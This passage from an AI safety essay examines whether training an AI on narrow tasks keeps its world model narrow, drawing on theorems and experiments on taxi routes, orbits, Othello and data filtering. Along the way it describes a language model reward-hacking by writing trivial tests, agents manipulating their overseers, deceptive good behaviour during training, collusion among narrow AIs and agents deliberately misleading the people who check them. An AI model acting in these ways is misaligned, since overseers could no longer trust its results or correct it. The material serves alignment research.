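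In another of their experiments, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, so that trivial code would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests the researchers had held back.

Both tasks were narrow, and the knowledge needed to cheat was part of each task. Keeping tasks narrow can therefore help prevent manipulation and large-scale plans, but it does little to stop an agent from exploiting its own scoring system.

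### Permission to be ignorant

The earlier results support the premise that tasks require a model to be accurate only about what affects them. A value-equivalent model can be wrong about anything that doesn't change the tested updates, but it can also be right about those things.

In the three-state example, suppose the third state is one in which a supervisor steps in. If an agent's model only has to give the right expected value for the function (10, 4, 0), it can put the chance of the supervisor stepping in anywhere between 0 and 0.38. The true chance is 0.2. The true model meets the requirement for any set of tasks, so narrowing the set can never rule it out.

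The theorem on goals has the same limitation. Shallower goals weaken its guarantee about an observer's estimate of a transition probability, but the agent may still know that probability exactly, just as a student who passes an arithmetic exam may also know calculus. Even the result on myopic agents shows only that an agent can choose perfectly between immediate goals without knowing the transition probabilities.

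A theorem would have to bound the agent's error from below to guarantee ignorance. Limited capacity sometimes provides such a bound. The restricted model in the previous section gives states 1 and 3 the same probability, while the true probabilities are 0.5 and 0.2, so its errors on the two states add up to at least 0.3. In a larger model, however, a size limit doesn't determine what the model gets wrong. A small network could use its capacity to predict its supervisor and neglect something harmless. The argument therefore depends on what training leaves out, which the next section examines.

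This also affects "knowledge-limited" safety arguments. An engineer can check that a system has no connection to a database, but to show that it can't infer what the database contains, they need evidence about the system itself, not just a description of its tasks.

### Three ways to narrow a task set

Developers can give an AI fewer goals, shorter goals, or rewards that depend on fewer variables.

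| Change to the task set | What the AI no longer has to know | Why it may know it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer goals | Differences between next states that the remaining goals value equally | In a deterministic environment, accurate Q-values for one goal usually determine every transition |
| Shorter goals | The exact size of probabilities, especially small ones | An agent can learn to act over longer periods than its rewards cover |
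| Fewer variables in the rewards | How variables that never affect the rewards change | Many variables affect the rewards indirectly |

The content of the goals matters more than their number. In the corridor with a lamp, one goal that depends on the lamp's colour requires more knowledge of that colour than a hundred goals that depend only on position. Similarly, one goal whose success depends on a supervisor's reaction can require more knowledge of the supervisor than many goals that don't involve people.

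#### Shorter goals

The usual way to shorten goals is to train the agent on immediate rewards only, which is the same as setting the discount factor γ to 0. Farquhar and colleagues add a second reward, in which an overseer rates how useful each action seems for the future. The agent maximizes

immediate reward + overseer's approval

at each step and ignores later rewards. They prove that an agent trained in this way has no incentive to influence later states or rewards, while an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent does. In the programming test, it earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

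The method removes an incentive but doesn't change what the agent knows. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the agent may know how to cheat over several steps but gains nothing by doing so. The agent can still behave in far-sighted ways, just as language models trained to predict the next word can write coherent paragraphs.

The approval reward also requires the agent to learn something about the overseer in order to predict approval, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has an incentive to manipulate that person. The method therefore makes the agent's goals shorter-term but adds the overseer to what it must model, which the proposal to keep tasks narrow is meant to leave out. A fixed, hand-written approval rule would avoid this, but could only approve actions its designers had thought of.

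*Open Problems with Myopia* explains that training on immediate rewards doesn't guarantee that an agent cares only about the present. Even an agent that cares only about the present can behave as if it were planning ahead. Suppose pressing a button gives the agent a reward of 1 now but reduces its reward in the next episode by 10. An agent that cares only about the current episode should press it. But if it believes that its predecessor reasoned exactly as it does, pressing means that the predecessor pressed too, so its reward this episode is 1 − 10 = −9. Refraining gives 0, so the agent refrains. An AI that behaves well in training in order to misbehave later would be making the same kind of trade between present and future reward.

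An agent can reason this way only if it has beliefs about its training and about earlier versions of itself. Short goals may therefore work better if the rewards also depend on few variables, because the agent may then not need a model of either.

#### Fewer variables

Keeping people out of a task entirely is hard. Kumar and Garrabrant note that a transit system serves human passengers, so specifying the problem already involves them. Even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who designed them.

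A task may still require only part of a model. For example, a warehouse robot has to predict where workers will walk, but not what they believe about it. It is therefore useful to ask which facts about people a task requires, and whether a dangerous plan would need them.

Drexler writes that developers can also limit the information a system receives, make it smaller by distillation, and restart it from a saved state so that it doesn't accumulate memories. Like limits on the task, these controls don't require anyone to understand how the system works internally.

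#### Dividing a broad task among specialists

Drexler also suggests combining narrow specialists to meet broad demands. The theorem on goals implies that if a collection of services handles every goal up to some depth well, its joint choices reveal the transition probabilities, even if no single service encodes them. If people coordinate the services, those people may hold some of the knowledge of these probabilities.

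Safety then depends on keeping the specialists apart. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that narrow AIs could collude. Drexler considers collusion fragile because developers can use diverse systems with different knowledge and have some of them check the others.

### What narrow tasks cost

The most obvious drawback of a narrow world model is lost competence. Drexler, who advocates narrow tasks, argues that some of them require broad knowledge. Machine translation, for example, only turns one text into another, but a good translator has to know about sport, history, chemistry and human motives. Drexler concludes that broad knowledge can be compatible with a safe, narrow task.

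Short-sighted training also has a drawback. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players thought was a mistake but that proved brilliant. An agent that depends on an overseer's approval has no reason to learn such a move if the overseer can't see its value. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend their method for today's systems because they think the harm it would prevent is still limited. They developed it for future systems with strongly superhuman abilities.

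Kumar and Garrabrant add that an AI without a model of people may be hard to put to good use. The owners of even a perfect theorem prover would still have to work out how to use it to improve people's lives. Someone has to translate what people want into well-specified problems, and explicit specifications tend to leave out things people care about.

#### Harm to things the AI doesn't model

An AI can't deliberately avoid damage that it can't predict. Suppose a factory's AI compares two schedules. One produces 100 units a day, and the other produces 101 but releases hot water that kills the fish in a river. If the reward counts only units, a model can be value equivalent whatever it predicts about the river, and the AI chooses the second schedule.

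The natural remedy is to include the river in the reward, but then the AI has to model it. The same conflict arises in the three-state example. If designers also require the agent to predict the supervisor's interventions correctly, so that it can avoid causing them, only the true model remains. Each safety requirement that the AI itself must meet adds another test, and some of these tests require the knowledge that the proposal is meant to withhold.

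*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) describes an AI that would affect the world as little as possible while still doing useful work, so that designers don't have to list everything that matters. Someone still has to measure the impact. If the AI does this while it plans, it needs a fairly broad model of what its actions change. If developers do it during training, the AI only has to learn which actions to avoid, but it may misjudge unfamiliar ones.

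#### Long tasks made of short ones

A task that looks narrow can contain many smaller ones. Suppose a robot repairs 20 machines a day, and each machine needs a new part with probability p. If the robot fetches a part whenever it finds a broken machine, it never needs to know p. Now suppose it must load its van each morning with the fewest parts that will cover all the day's repairs at least 95% of the time. It needs three parts if p is 0.05 and four if p is 0.1, so its choice reveals something about p. The repairs are the same, but the daily task includes a decision much like those in the proof of the theorem on goals.

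Long tasks don't always require such decisions, since an agent may complete one long routine by following fixed steps.

Goal depth is also different from task duration. Evaluators often describe an AI's abilities by how long a skilled person would need for the same tasks. Watching a kiln for eight hours until it reaches the right temperature is one sub-goal, while pressing 20 buttons in a given order is 20 sub-goals and takes less than a minute. A limit of one hour per task therefore wouldn't limit goal depth, and evidence that an AI can do eight-hour tasks doesn't show which value of n to use in the theorem.

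### Safety that depends on accurate models

Other researchers want AI systems or their overseers to have better world models. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) combines a world model that predicts the effects of an AI's outputs, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the AI against the specification and gives a quantitative guarantee.

Such a guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose the specification allows an action only if the chance of reaching the third state is at most 0.1. In the three-state example, the true chance is 0.2, so the verifier should reject the action. The model (0.367, 0.633, 0) passes the test on (10, 4, 0), but it puts this chance at 0, so a verifier using it would approve the action. A model that is accurate enough for the AI's task may therefore be too inaccurate for checking whether the AI is safe.

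For a single step, the verifier needs accurate predictions only about the states that the specification mentions, so it doesn't always need the complete true model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks world models by level. Level 0 has no explicit model, only assumptions about the world that are implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a trained simulator whose workings nobody understands. Level 5 also has no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. The specification "the system never sends more than ten messages an hour" could meet that standard because it concerns only the system's own output, but "the system never harms anyone" needs a model of the world.

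*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a "Scientist AI", a system that makes predictions but doesn't act on its own goals. It could serve as a guardrail by predicting whether another AI's proposed action could plausibly cause harm. This can be combined with narrow tasks, since only the guardrail needs a broad model. The separation may weaken if the agent trains on the guardrail's decisions, because thousands of approvals and refusals give it a reason to learn the guardrail's criteria, just as training on an overseer's approval gives an agent a reason to learn about the overseer.

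Richens and colleagues expect AI systems that learn without an explicit model to become capable in environments that people can't yet model, where overseers would have trouble checking the systems' plans. They suggest that overseers extract the world model from an agent's choices, which their theorem implies is possible. On this view, narrow tasks are a disadvantage, because a narrow agent's choices reveal less of that model.

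Extraction has practical limits. The experiment by Richens and colleagues had only 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. An environment described by 30 yes-or-no variables has about a billion states, and with two actions the number of combinations is about 2 × 10¹⁸. Asking about each one is impossible, and Richens and colleagues call for algorithms that scale better. The error bound also assumes a known limit on the agent's failure rate. Overseers who don't understand the environment can't easily calculate the best achievable chance of success, so they may not know whether the agent meets that limit. An agent that deliberately chose badly would also mislead them.

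These proposals disagree with the narrow-task proposal mainly about whether the danger lies in what a system knows or in how it uses that knowledge. Kumar and Garrabrant think developers should decide early whether an AI will model people. They argue that if modelling people is a good idea, it has to be done very well, and otherwise it is best avoided completely. A partial model could be worse than a very good one or none. For example, an AI might accurately predict which designs people will approve, but not which they would still want after living with them.

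## Whether narrowly trained systems end up with narrow world models

The proposal to keep an AI's tasks narrow assumes that a system doesn't learn what its tasks don't require. The theorems establish only what a system may get wrong, so we need experiments to find out whether it does. Most of the evidence comes from small networks trained to predict sequences in environments whose rules the researchers know. According to *MetaOthello* (2026), interpretability researchers say such a network has a world model if its internal state is enough to reconstruct the environment's state. Reinforcement learning researchers use the term for a model of how the state changes. Most of the experiments test whether a network represents the state, and a few also test whether it has learned how the state changes.

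### Taxi rides

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next turn of taxi rides through Manhattan. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. The networks were not given a map of the 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes after random changes to street lengths, and a third on random walks.

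All three networks did very well on the usual tests. Nearly 100% of their top predicted next turns were legal, and 97% of the routes from the network trained on shortest routes were the true shortest ones. The researchers then replaced some of that network's turns with random legal ones. Replacing 1% of the turns reduced the share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, and replacing 75% reduced it to zero. The network trained on random walks still produced valid routes 74% of the time with 75% of its turns replaced. But the map the researchers drew from this network's routes contained impossible streets, and they concluded that none of the networks had recovered the map of Manhattan.

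Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same kinds of network and reached a different conclusion about random walks. The table shows the share of intersections that a simple readout of the network's activations identified at least 90% of the time, and how often a readout correctly predicted the next intersection after a turn. The detour test forced the network to take its least likely legal turn 75% of the time.

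| Training routes | Intersections identified | Next intersection correct | Success on detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |

The network trained on random walks has an accurate map and uses it. When Beckmann and his co-authors changed its encoded position to another intersection next to the destination, it chose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of 200 cases. When they inserted a random intersection instead, it did so in 8%. Most of its illegal turns happened when it lost track of its position on long rides that had strayed far from the destination. Such rides were very rare in training.

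The other two networks support the claim that a network doesn't learn what its task doesn't need. They were almost perfect on their own kind of route but had learned little about streets off those routes, though they did learn a kind of compass that pointed toward the destination. Network size doesn't explain the difference, because the second and third networks in the table were the same size, though the third had more than twice as much training data. How much of the map the first network lacks also depends on the test, since Vafa and colleagues' own readout identified its current intersection 91% of the time.

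The training objective matters too. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), networks trained on taxi rides implied a more consistent map when they were also trained to predict their own next internal state. In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison of two smaller networks trained on random walks, this extra objective raised the share of correctly predicted next intersections from 81.9% to 94.8%.

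### Planetary orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further on a small sample of the gravitational forces in our solar system, and its predictions of the other forces were poor. In a larger test, they searched for a formula that matched the network's predicted forces in each of five samples of solar systems, and found five different formulas, three of which didn't depend on distance.

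This failure is less surprising than it sounds, because predicting an orbit doesn't require knowing the force. Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. The force test also required the size of the force, which positions alone don't determine. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but the mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier star.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found another problem. The 2025 network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other, but it only partly succeeded. They instead trained transformers on continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions the network could see. The table shows how well a linear readout recovered the ellipse's shape and the force (R²).

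| Past positions visible | Shape of the ellipse | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

Newton's law predicts the next position from only the current and previous ones, while fitting an ellipse works better with many positions. Both networks learned to predict orbits, and the one with the longer memory was more accurate. The task therefore allowed at least two models, and the length of a network's memory determined which one it learned. The values of 0.9 don't show that the networks learned both models, because the force depends on the position, which the networks receive as input.

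### Board games

A transformer trained on the board game Othello is the best-known example of a network that learned more than its training data explicitly included. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained the transformer on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or the board. The moves were legal but chosen at random rather than to win, as *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) points out.

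The researchers then trained a small second network to read the board from the transformer's activations. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, give this readout's error rates as 1.7% for the trained transformer and 26.2% for an untrained one. Because a readout can guess much of the board even from an untrained network, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) used a stricter baseline, the accuracy possible for someone who knows where the discs are but never flips them. A linear readout of the current player's and the opponent's discs was 99% accurate, which closed 92% of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score. The network also uses its internal board. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), editing the board in the network's activations made it predict moves that were legal on the edited board.

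These results show that a network can learn information its task requires without being given it directly. Legal moves depend on the board, so the results don't show that a network also learns information its task doesn't require.

A better test is whether the network distinguishes boards when the difference doesn't affect its next prediction. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict Othello moves, then trained them further to output the board. When a network output the wrong board, that board often still had the right legal moves. Other tests showed that the networks treated boards with the same legal moves as more alike than boards with different legal moves. This is close to value equivalence. But two boards with the same legal moves now may have different legal moves later, so the networks were missing information they needed to predict the rest of the game.

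The kind of training games matters as much in Othello as the kind of route does in Manhattan. Vafa and colleagues tested one network trained on championship games and another trained on random games. The championship network mostly failed to recognize when two openings led to the same board, and it failed as soon as they forced unexpected moves. The random-game network was nearly perfect on both tests, but it also had far more training data, since there were only about 140,000 championship games.

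Even a large training set may leave errors that ordinary play doesn't reveal. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested chess networks with adversaries, programs that look for sequences of moves on which the network fails. For most networks, at least one adversary succeeded almost every time.

### Why a network may learn more than its task needs

The strongest evidence against the claim that narrow training produces narrow world models comes from Letcher and colleagues' Reacher and MountainCar agents. The agents trained on four goals, but their models were accurate enough for quite different ones. MuZero's model, by contrast, was inaccurate for actions its policy rarely took. There are at least three reasons to expect some systems, but not others, to learn more than their training tasks require.

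#### The true dynamics may be the simplest

In a grid world, the rule "move one square in the chosen direction unless there is a wall" applies to every square. A model that is accurate near the reward and wrong elsewhere needs the same rule plus a list of exceptions, so a network may find it harder to learn than the rule alone. The same is true of a robot arm, because its equations of motion hold in every position.

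No single rule describes all of Manhattan's streets. Many run in a regular pattern, but a driver has to learn the exceptions and one-way streets one by one, so a compass and some knowledge of common routes are simpler than the full map. Facts about a particular supervisor may be more like Manhattan's streets than like the equations of an arm, although facts about people in general follow regular patterns too.

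#### Tasks share parameters

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained networks on seven geometric tasks about 5,075 real cities, such as calculating the distance between two cities or checking whether two line segments cross. The networks were given only code numbers for the cities and the answers, not the coordinates. A linear readout could still recover the coordinates from most of the networks that had learned only one task.

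Networks with no tasks in common developed more similar representations when each learned more tasks. On a scale where 1 means identical apart from rotation and scaling, their similarity rose to about 0.85 in most of the layers tested. Park describes this as partial evidence that fewer representations suffice for many tasks than for a few, the same narrowing as in value equivalence. Networks could not learn the crossing task alone but learned it easily alongside any of the others, so what a network learns for one task can be useful for another.

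New knowledge doesn't always spread in this way. Park took a network that had learned all seven tasks and trained it further on one task to add 100 invented cities. When that task was calculating angles, the network could also use the new cities in the other tasks, but when it was calculating distances, the network could use them only for distances.

#### Pretraining comes first

A language model learns to predict general text before anyone trains it for a narrow job. Predicting that text well takes some knowledge of the people, institutions and machines it describes, even though next-word prediction is nominally a single task. Narrow training therefore starts from a broad world model, and it usually doesn't reward the network for forgetting what the new job doesn't need. Park cites several studies suggesting that such training forms only a thin wrapper around what the network already knows.

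*Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) shows that models can learn much of what they need to predict a robot's views from general data. Its models were trained on a mixture of text, images, videos and recordings of robots moving, totaling 200 billion tokens (the small units into which these models divide their data). They predicted the robots' views competitively even when only 1% of the data came from robots, and a larger share helped very little.

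The claim that unneeded knowledge stays out is therefore weakest for systems built on language models. It is stronger for networks trained from scratch, which learn something only if it reduces the training loss by enough. In one of Vakalis's environments, a hidden coefficient could be worked out from the training data, but using it would have reduced the prediction loss by only about 0.3%. No readout recovered it from the trained networks. When Vakalis added an output that had to predict the coefficient, a readout recovered it well (R² = 0.78) in one run, but another run succeeded only after a tenfold increase in the weight of the new output. These experiments were small and exploratory, and a larger network might learn the coefficient without the added output.

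### Limiting data instead of tasks

Developers can also keep knowledge out of a system by removing it from the training data. In theory, this can guarantee a minimum error. Suppose a supervisor steps in with probability 0.2 in one world and 0.6 in another, and the training data would look the same in both. A network trained on these data gives the same estimate either way, so its error must be at least 0.2 in at least one of the two worlds. Narrowing the task set guarantees no minimum error, because the true model always remains admissible.

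*Deep Ignorance* (2025) applies this idea to language models by filtering their pretraining data. It reports that filtering gives open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain, safeguards that resist tampering. A model that knows something but has learned not to say it is more vulnerable, because further training may undo its refusals. Filtering differs from training on a narrow task, since a filtered model can still do a wide range of jobs.

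Filtering works only if the remaining data don't reveal what the filter removed. This condition is easier to meet for a specialized technical subject than for human behaviour, which is part of almost all text. The filter may also have to be very thorough. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, 1% of the data was enough for good predictions about robots, although that was still 2 billion tokens. A topic that makes up a much smaller share of the data could have less effect.

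Filtering the training data also doesn't limit what a system learns later. A user can put the missing information in a prompt, and an agent with a search tool can look it up. Training on a narrow task has a similar weakness if the agent keeps learning while it works.

For networks that predict taxi routes or Othello moves, limiting the data is the same as limiting the task, because each recorded sequence provides both the information and the target. Beckmann and colleagues call data the most important influence on what their networks learned. Their results are therefore better evidence about the effects of limiting what a system sees than of limiting what it has to do.

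### An experiment that would decide the question

A decisive experiment would vary only the tasks. Suppose a simulated warehouse has a robot, boxes, a battery and a supervisor who inspects some of the shelves. Networks of the same size would learn from the same recorded transitions. One network's rewards would depend only on the boxes, a second's on the boxes and the battery, and a third's on the boxes, the battery and the supervisor. The researchers would then measure each network's error in predicting the supervisor.

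The researchers would first have to make sure that the first two task sets don't require modelling the supervisor's behaviour. If the supervisor sometimes blocks an aisle, predicting where she will be can help even a robot that only moves boxes. This is easy to check in the simulation, since they can change the supervisor's transition probabilities and see whether any value changes.

Two existing experiments come close to testing this. Vakalis kept the network, environment and training procedure fixed and found that each extra prediction target made one more hidden number recoverable from the network's state. Giving a single target more weight didn't have this effect, and shuffling the targets removed it. This supports the claim that unneeded variables stay out of the state, at least when nothing else in training supplies them. But Vakalis measured whether the state contained a variable,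 not whether the network predicted how it would change. Park also kept the world fixed and varied the tasks, but each task came with its own training data, and all seven tasks depended on the coordinates, so no coordinate was unneeded.

The researchers would have to measure prediction error directly, because doing well on the task doesn't show that the network predicts well. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) rewarded agents for predicting the next state of their environment, and gave some of them mismatched targets. The agents with mismatched targets predicted much less accurately but kept substantial gains on the tasks.

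The measurements also need a baseline, such as an untrained network, and many repeated runs. Vakalis trained 20 networks in exactly the same way near the point where a variable just becomes readable, and the variable was readable in nine of them.

The experiment would be most informative if the researchers repeated it with larger networks, with and without pretraining, and with supervisors whose behaviour varies in regularity. If the error on the supervisor stayed near the baseline in every version, narrow tasks would be a reliable way to limit a world model. If the error fell as the networks grew, the original high error would come from limited capacity and could disappear in larger systems. If it fell only for regular supervisors, developers would have to check how well the withheld facts can be predicted from everything else. If pretraining made the three task sets equivalent, narrowing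 a language model's tasks would do little to limit its world model.

Finally, the researchers should train each network a little further on the supervisor and compare its learning speed with that of a network starting from scratch. If it learns much faster, it probably already had relevant knowledge that the first measurement missed.
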